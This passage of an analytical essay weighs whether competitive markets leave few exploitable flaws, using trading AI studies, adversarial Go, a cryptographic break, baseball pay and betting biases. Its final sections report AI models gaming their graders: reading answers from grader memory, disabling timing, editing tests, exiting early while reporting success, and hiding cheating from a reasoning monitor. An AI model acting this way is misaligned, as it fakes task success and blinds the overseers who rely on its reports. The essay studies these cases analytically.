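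Renaissance also ran funds for the public, and Cornell found their returns mundane, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while the public funds had double-digit losses, as Oster and Burton note. The firm could not produce returns anything like Medallion's for outsiders, so skill alone was evidently not enough to earn them.

An AI as good as Medallion would find exploitable flaws for decades, contrary to the market argument, but it could not take unlimited money out of the market. The $10 billion cap applies only to the strategies that Renaissance found. An AI that discovered different ones could earn profits on top of Medallion's.

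### How current models trade

People designed Medallion's algorithms. More recently, researchers have tested whether a general-purpose language model can trade profitably when given market data and asked what to buy.

Many of these tests use historical data, and the model may have read about what happened next. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. A rank correlation is 1 if the guesses put the shares in the right order, and zero if they are no better than random. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which might be luck. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that restricting the model to documents from before the date of the trade doesn't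 help, because the knowledge is in the model itself.

This kind of memory has probably inflated many published results. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five well-known trading systems, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The systems traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in mid-2021 and in the second half of 2024, two periods with comparable market conditions. All five did much worse in the later period.

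Researchers can also let future information into a test by matching news to prices by date alone. A headline published at 4:05 p.m. is then treated as available for a trade at 4:00 p.m., when the American market closes. Wang simulated a rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. It gained 0.32% per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when he used the time of publication and traded at the next opening.

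Wang then ran six small and medium-sized models from four companies through three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. The models chose among 56 large American companies every five trading days, and saw each headline only after its publication. He tested each period both with the real names and with the names and dates hidden. In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, 78% of the return came from market-wide movements and from favouring certain types of share, such as those of fast-growing companies.

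He also compared each decision with the same decision about a random share from the same industry on the same day. On average the models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile, where chance would give the 50th. The models tended to buy the companies with the best news, but news barely helped predict share prices over the next five days. Two of the models earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. This agrees with Martineau's and Dehkordi's findings that large companies' share prices reflect news before an ordinary trader can act.

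Stronger models have not done much better. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models, each from a different company, the prices of 300 large Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid the names and dates, and checked that other models could rarely identify them. After they removed the effects of the market and of investment style, one model's choice of shares added about nothing and the other nine models' choices lost money. In a separate check, one model bought a share it recognized as a "defensive blue-chip", but made no trade in any of 25 trials when the researchers hid the name and left the numbers the same. The models saw only prices, so the result doesn't show what they could do with company accounts or news.

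Some researchers do report success. *TradingMoE* (2026) describes a system that traded with pretend money from April to June 2026, using a model released in March, so the outcome can't have been in the model's training data. The system beat the others in the comparison, but three months is a short time, and beating other trading systems is easier than beating the market.

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) hid the companies' names from its trading system, which beat SPY, the S&P 500 fund, on risk-adjusted return in all 20 runs. But the runs differed only in their random starting points and covered the same period, so they are far from 20 independent successes. Two variants of the system beat SPY in only 12 and 10 of their 20 runs. The system's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.015 with later returns, and buying the shares it rated highest would have lost money.

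By contrast, *MemTrial* (2026) found that after the training data ended, one kind of trading agent did worse than a portfolio split equally among all the assets when run on five of the six models tested. With the sixth, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent was ahead by 0.08 percentage points a month over eight months.

Live trading avoids the memory problem because models can't have memorized prices that don't exist yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade American shares and bet on Polymarket in real time, and *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared live agents with buying and holding. But each day can be traded live only once. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points, so the ranking in a single live contest is mostly noise.

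The tests are also too short to detect modest skill. To stand out from luck, the ratio of a trader's alpha to its yearly variation has to be at least about 2 divided by the square root of the number of years. For the 217 trading days that Wang used in 2026, the threshold is 2.2. A very good professional might manage a ratio of 1, and would need about four years to distinguish that from luck. So these tests would probably reveal a model as good as the Medallion fund, but they would miss one that was only as good as a successful fund manager.

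Even so, I think the results support premise 5 for the models available now, when somebody gives them a page of data and asks for a decision. The results are much weaker evidence about an AI that works the way Renaissance did, because none of these tests let a model collect its own data, write its own programs, test thousands of patterns and throw away nearly all of them.

### Two systems that experts had searched

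In two cases outside finance, a new kind of searcher found a serious flaw in something that experts had already examined closely.

The first is the board game Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. Human players learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

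KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it had probably faced very few opponents who played like this. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-built positions containing the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

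A system that nobody can beat may still have a weakness. Until 2023, a Go player had good reason to think KataGo was instrumentally efficient relative to all humans, but she would have been wrong. The attacker didn't have to be a better player in general, which supports the commenter's objection on Arbital.

A market is harder to attack in this way. Tony Wang's program could play as many games as it needed against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A trader who experiments on a real market pays for every failed attempt and may be facing different opponents by the next week. KataGo is also a single player, while a price depends on many traders with different methods. If one of them has a blind spot, another can profit from it and correct the price. That protection would be weaker if, as Simonian expects, firms' AI models came to share the same blind spots.

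The second case is HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious problem. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported that September.

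Here the AI searched better than the people before it, at least on this problem, so this is direct evidence against the idea behind premise 5. But the experts who reviewed HAWK had much less to gain than traders do. Nobody was using the method yet, so there was nothing to steal, and the main reward for breaking it was a publication. A stock market also attracts more people, who search for flaws every day.

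The cost of searching also matters. If finding one pricing mistake cost $100,000, the lone trader in the earlier example would need a share to be mispriced by $2, or 5% of its price, to break even. A smaller mistake would be enough in a more heavily traded share.

The biggest difference is that HAWK's weakness was a mathematical fact. Anyone with enough skill could work it out from the published design, and other people could check the attack once Claude had found it. A share price depends partly on events that haven't happened, which no amount of reasoning about public documents will reveal. Some pricing mistakes are more like HAWK's weakness, though. A company's accounts may contain figures that cannot all be true, or a drug firm's published data may show that its main product is unlikely to work. An AI that reasons better than the analysts could find such mistakes first, even if it knew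 no more than they did about future events.

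## Which other environments share the conditions of a liquid market

Premise 6 of the market argument is that other environments that matter are like markets. This holds only for environments with the features that make big stock markets hard to exploit. HAWK, for example, was searched for exploitable flaws far less than a stock market is.

The evidence from finance points to five conditions under which competition removes flaws. Many skilled people search for flaws, whoever finds one keeps the gain, using it is cheap and legal, searchers soon learn whether an idea works, and using the flaw removes it. A flaw can persist when only one of these conditions is missing. Palm's stock stayed overpriced because betting against it cost so much. Latency arbitrage meets the first four conditions, but using it doesn't remove the flaw.

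| Environment | Many skilled searchers | Finder keeps the gain | Cheap and legal to use | Fast feedback | Use removes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stocks | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes for pricing mistakes, no for rule flaws |
| Small stocks | Few | Yes, but the sums are small | Legal, but trading is expensive | Yes | Yes |
| Betting markets | Some | Yes, but the sums are small | Legal in many places, often with high fees | Yes | Yes |
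| Professional sport | A few dozen clubs | Yes, in wins | Yes, within the league's rules on pay | No, a season or more | Slowly, as rivals copy |
| A company's internal metrics | Staff who know them well | Yes, in bonuses | Cheap, sometimes illegal | Yes | No |
| A simulator | A few researchers and the AI | Only as a score | Yes | Very fast | No |
| An AI training task | Mostly the model in training | Only as a score | Yes | Very fast | No, and training makes its use more common |

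Small stocks differ from large ones mainly in how much a searcher can earn, and the drift after earnings announcements lasted longest among them.

A company's internal metrics can share some conditions of a liquid market, but exploiting a flaw in them may not reduce the reward for exploiting it again. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers set branch staff high targets for selling new accounts, and some staff met them by opening accounts customers had not asked for, up to 3.5 million between 2009 and 2016 by the bank's later estimate. Staff knew the system well, kept their jobs or earned bonuses by gaming it, and found out quickly whether a trick worked. But each fake account counted towards the target, however many came before it. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, and others carried on. It dropped the targets only after regulators fined it $185 million in 2016.

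### Baseball and the price of a walk

Professional sport is a good test outside finance because clubs compete hard and publish detailed results, so researchers can compare what a skill is worth with what clubs pay for it. In baseball, a batter can reach base by hitting the ball or by a walk, which he earns when the pitcher throws four bad pitches. Batting average, the traditional measure of a batter, ignores walks, as does slugging percentage, which gives extra credit for long hits. On-base percentage counts both hits and walks.

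Michael Lewis's 2003 book *Moneyball* tells how Billy Beane, who ran the Oakland Athletics, hired players who were good at getting on base, a skill that other clubs paid too little for. In 2002 Oakland won 103 of its 162 games with one of the smallest payrolls in baseball.

Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested this story with two sets of regressions. The first related a team's share of games won to its on-base and slugging percentages and those of its opponents. The coefficient was about 2.0 for on-base percentage and 0.9 for slugging. Raising on-base percentage by 0.010 would add about 3.3 wins in a season, while the same rise in slugging would add about 1.5.

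The second set related the logarithm of a player's salary to his statistics from the previous season, allowing for how much he played, his position and his freedom to negotiate. For salaries from 2000 to 2003, the coefficient was about 0.8 for on-base percentage and 2.5 for slugging. An extra 0.010 of on-base percentage thus raised a player's pay by less than 1%, while the same amount of slugging raised it by about 2.5%, even though it won fewer than half as many games. In 2004, the first season after the book came out, the coefficients were about 3.7 for on-base percentage and 2.2 for slugging, much closer to what each skill contributed to winning.

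One season is weak evidence, and the two statistics overlap because both count hits. So in 2007 Hakes and Sauer repeated the analysis on salaries from 1986 to 2006, with separate measures for walks, batting average and power. As in the first analysis, the reward for walks jumped in 2004, but by 2006 it had fallen back to its 2003 level.

Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, extended the data to 2012 and found a slower change. They estimated that a free agent (a player who can sign with any club) of average ability would have earned about $36,000 more in 2000, and about $125,000 more in 2010, if he had walked in one more plate appearance in a hundred. A 1% rise in a player's walk rate was associated with 0.15% more pay in 1998–2002, 0.24% in 2003–2007 and 0.21% in 2008–2012. They conclude that the market had corrected by 2006,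 after overshooting, and that the jump in 2004 was a brief departure from a change that took decades. The value of each skill in winning games hardly moved over the same period, so the change was in what clubs paid for those skills.

Other economists doubt that there was a mistake to correct. In *Moneyball Revisited*, Yashiki and Nakazono (2021) point out that slugging percentages vary more than on-base percentages, so a rise of 0.010 is a bigger step in on-base percentage. When they measured both in standard deviations, slugging contributed more to winning, and they suggest that *Moneyball* may have made pay less efficient. They are right about the units, but this matters less than it seems for the question of underpayment. Rescaling a statistic changes its estimated effects on wins and pay by roughly the same proportion, so a player's pay for each extra win stays about the same.

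*Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, by Holmes, Simmons and Berri, is a stronger challenge to the book *Moneyball*. It covers free agents signing new contracts, whose pay is closest to a market price, and finds no long-term change in the reward for getting on base. But according to Baseball Prospectus, a website on baseball statistics, Brown, Link and Rubin found that on-base percentage was a significant predictor of free agents' pay in only one year between 1996 and 2002, and in six of the nine years from 2003 to 2011. Duquette's *Major league baseball's Moneyball at age 15* also supports the book, with 45 seasons of data and evidence that clubs moved their payrolls towards its advice. Clubs probably did underpay for walks, though it is uncertain by how much, and how far the book helped to end the mistake.

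If so, the mistake lasted a long time even though rich clubs were competing to find such mistakes. The writer Bill James had argued for the value of getting on base since the late 1970s, and anyone could calculate on-base percentage from published results. But only about 30 clubs could act on it. A club that tried the idea had to wait months to see whether it worked, and luck could easily hide the answer. Clubs also set pay close to the league minimum for most players in their first three years, and many other players had long contracts, so even a well-informed club could change its spending on only part of its team each winter.

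Baumer and Zimbalist think later mistakes may last longer, because clubs now keep their analysis secret. They also note that if clubs start to overpay for walks, a manager who ignores the statistics may do better for a while than one who follows them.

### Bets on outsiders

Betting markets are closer to stock markets, because bets pay cash and are settled quickly. Yet they contain one of the oldest known pricing mistakes, the favourite–longshot bias. Bets on unlikely winners (longshots) tend to return less than bets on likely ones (favourites). Griffith described this bias at American racetracks in 1949.

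*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used the official record of every horse that started a race in the United States from 1992 to 2001, about 6.4 million starts. Betting on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for betting at random and 5.5% for betting on the favourite in every race. The pattern had barely changed since Griffith's time.

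A long-lasting pattern need not be a mistake. Bettors may enjoy long odds and knowingly accept worse returns for the thrill, just as investors accept lower returns for safety, or they may overestimate small chances. Snowberg and Wolfers tested these explanations using bets on which two horses will finish first and second, in order. Simple bets on horses at odds of 4/1 and 9/1 both lose about 18%. If bettors judge both horses' chances equally well, the two possible orders of finish should also give similar returns. If they love risk, they should accept a worse return on the less likely order, with the 9/1 horse first. The prices of the combined bets fit mistaken judgement better.

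American tracks put all the bets on a race into a pool, keep a cut and share the rest among the winners. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) reports that a $1 bet returns 85 cents on average at even odds and 63 cents at 30/1. A bettor who knows about this bias can lose less by backing favourites, but she still loses. She also can't bet against a longshot except by backing all the other horses and paying the cut on each bet, much like the investors who couldn't sell overpriced houses short. The paper attributes the bias's survival partly to the tracks' cut, which stops arbitrageurs from removing all of it. At some tracks, favourites and longshots return about the same.

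If this explanation is right, the bias should shrink where betting is cheaper and people can bet against an outcome. British data give some support. In *Forecasting horse race outcomes*, Smith and Vaughan Williams (2010) found less bias in flat racing in the five years after 2000 than in the five seasons before. Betfair, which lets people bet against a horse and charges much less than a track, opened in 2000, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the change.

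The favourite-longshot bias persists elsewhere. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, found it in about 454,000 bets on European soccer from 2005 to 2025 and about 263,000 on professional tennis from 2010 to 2025. The same bookmakers' odds respond very well to news. When teams began to play without crowds in 2020, bookmakers halved their estimate of home advantage, and later results showed they were right. Whelan found no bias in American bookmakers' odds on basketball and baseball. He suggests that bookmakers price these sports more competitively because games nearly every night keep customers coming back.

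Newer prediction markets have not removed the bias either, even though a trader on Kalshi can bet against any outcome by buying a No contract. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 prices there from 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Small errors in probability can cause large losses at these prices, since a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average. Traders who posted offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%, often within days. The bias appeared in every year, though it was smaller in 2025. Outside the quietest markets, it was no weaker where trading was heavier.

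Bürgi and colleagues give three possible reasons why nobody had competed this profit away. First, the contracts were small. The median contract attracted about $9,000 in total, and even the busiest tenth averaged only about $526,000, so a professional firm had little to gain. Second, the bets were risky, as the return on a single favourite had a standard deviation of 33%. This reason is less convincing, because spreading the money over 1,000 independent contracts would reduce that to about 1%. Third, traders may not have known about the pattern on Kalshi, in which case publication should shrink it, as it shrank the patterns in share returns.

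On Polymarket the bias is smaller and harder to estimate. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades from 2022 to March 2026. Contracts bought below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, but a few large events affected this figure so much that the true value could be zero. These longshots lost 6% on average when each contract counted equally, but gained 4% when related contracts were grouped by event and each event counted equally. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency and absent in sport.

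Contracts bought at 90 cents or more returned 0.83%. Buyers spent about $9.7 billion on them, so if they had all held to the end, they would have gained about $80 million in total over more than three years. That is very little for a firm that could put the same effort into the stock market. After more than 75 years, the bias has disappeared where competition is strong and shrunk in some other places, but an observant newcomer would usually find it either unprofitable or too small to earn a living from.

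### Environments that the model searches first

Nobody has searched a new simulator or training task for flaws the way bettors have searched even a racetrack's odds. A developer builds it, a few colleagues may check it, and then a model makes thousands or millions of attempts at it, which is often the first serious search. In software-writing tasks, the grader is usually a set of automated tests that run the model's code and check its output. The developer assumes that code that passes the tests does the job, which is the kind of false assumption that Krakovna and colleagues blamed for the sliding robot.

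In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how often OpenAI's o3 exploited its graders. The model did so in 0.7% of runs on a collection of software tasks and about 30% of runs on a collection of AI research tasks, including every run of one task. In one run, o3 had to make a program faster. It wrote code that found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned that answer, and disabled the step the grader needed to time it properly. METR thinks the rates probably differ because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

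These tasks were meant to be sound, so METR's rates depend on both how many tasks had a usable flaw and how often o3 exploited one. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini isolated how often models exploit flaws by giving every task one. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them. On one set of tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests from the model cut cheating to almost nothing. Stricter instructions nearly stopped it on short programming puzzles but helped much less on the larger projects.

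Both studies tested models from 2025, but Gray Swan's tracker suggests that the rate still depends heavily on the model, and how many flaws there are to exploit depends on the developer.

### Patching compared with arbitrage

The flaws in training tasks are rule flaws, so using them does not remove them. Training makes matters worse, because it rewards whatever scores well. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the odds that the AI will use an exploit, rather than do the task honestly, by

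e^(ηΔ),

where Δ is the extra reward from the exploit and η sets how fast the AI learns. Suppose the AI uses the exploit in one attempt out of 1,000, and each round doubles the odds. After ten rounds it cheats about half the time, and after fifteen about 97% of the time. Among traders, Δ would shrink as more of them joined in. In training it stays the same until someone changes the grader.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening while OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks. The model learned to make a program exit early and report success before all the tests had run. The model came to use this trick on most of the tasks where it could work, and continued until engineers fixed the environment and penalized the behaviour.

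A developer has more reason to make such repairs than an exchange that profits from speed races, because a faulty grader makes the model less useful. The developer can also change the grader without asking anyone. Once it notices a problem, it can probably fix the flaw far sooner than baseball clubs changed what they paid players.

But the developer first has to notice the flaw, and the exploit can continue without anyone losing money. An AI that has found a flaw gets its reward without reporting it, and its rising score looks like progress. Baker and colleagues used a second AI model to look for cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the first model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. When they trained the first model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, so a penalty can hide a flaw instead of removing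 it.

If new flaws appear at a steady rate, the average number open at any moment is that rate multiplied by their average lifetime. By 2011 the thousand or so daily price gaps between the E-mini and SPY were open for a total of about seven seconds in a trading day of six and a half hours, so someone who checked at a random moment would almost never have seen one. If a developer adds 50 faulty tasks a week and takes three weeks on average to notice and repair each one, an average of 150 are open at any moment, and the model is working on them all day. The three weeks are only an illustration, since developers rarely publish how long their flaws last, but the comparison doesn't need precise figures.

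### Choosing the most searched environment as the example

People cite stock markets in this debate because they already know that these markets are hard to beat. That is largely because stock markets attract more skilled people looking for flaws, and offer them higher rewards, than any other environment. Choosing an example because it lacks easy flaws and then concluding that easy flaws are scarce in general is selection bias, and the bias can be large.

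In the earlier table of searchers, a flaw survived 4% of the time with nine searchers, 49% with two and always with none. If 100 environments had one flaw each, and one environment attracted nine searchers, nine attracted two each and the other 90 attracted nobody, about 94 of the flaws would survive. Someone who had looked only at the busiest environment would have expected four to survive, from the 4% rate.

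The proportions are invented, and a defender of premise 6 can fairly reply that some environments matter more than others. An agent that wants money will look where there is money to be made, and people have already searched many of those places hard for flaws. The average for such an agent should give finance more weight than a simple count does. But an AI that is scored on finishing software tasks or keeping customers satisfied works in environments where nobody could have made a living by looking for flaws.

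Cases from the other side of the debate are also a biased sample, weighted towards exploitable flaws. Lewis wrote about on-base percentage because clubs had mispriced it, and a book about a correctly priced skill would have sold few copies. Baumer and Zimbalist found that pay for batting average stayed in nearly the same proportion to its value for 28 years. The favourite–longshot bias is famous because it lasted. Collections of AI exploits contain only the ones that worked.

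The differences within finance are more informative than either kind of example, because they show how the number of flaws changes as people search less intensely. Patterns in returns lasted longer in small companies than in large ones, and price gaps were wider on PredictIt, which has tight betting limits, than between Polymarket and Kalshi. If that trend extends to places with hardly any searchers, they should have more flaws than large stocks do.

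A fair estimate for the world as a whole would require choosing environments before knowing anything about their flaws, searching each with the same effort, and reporting the searches that found nothing. METR's count comes closer to this than most because it includes the runs in which o3 did not cheat. But the rate of cheating differed by a factor of about forty between its two collections of tasks, so a single average might describe very few environments well.
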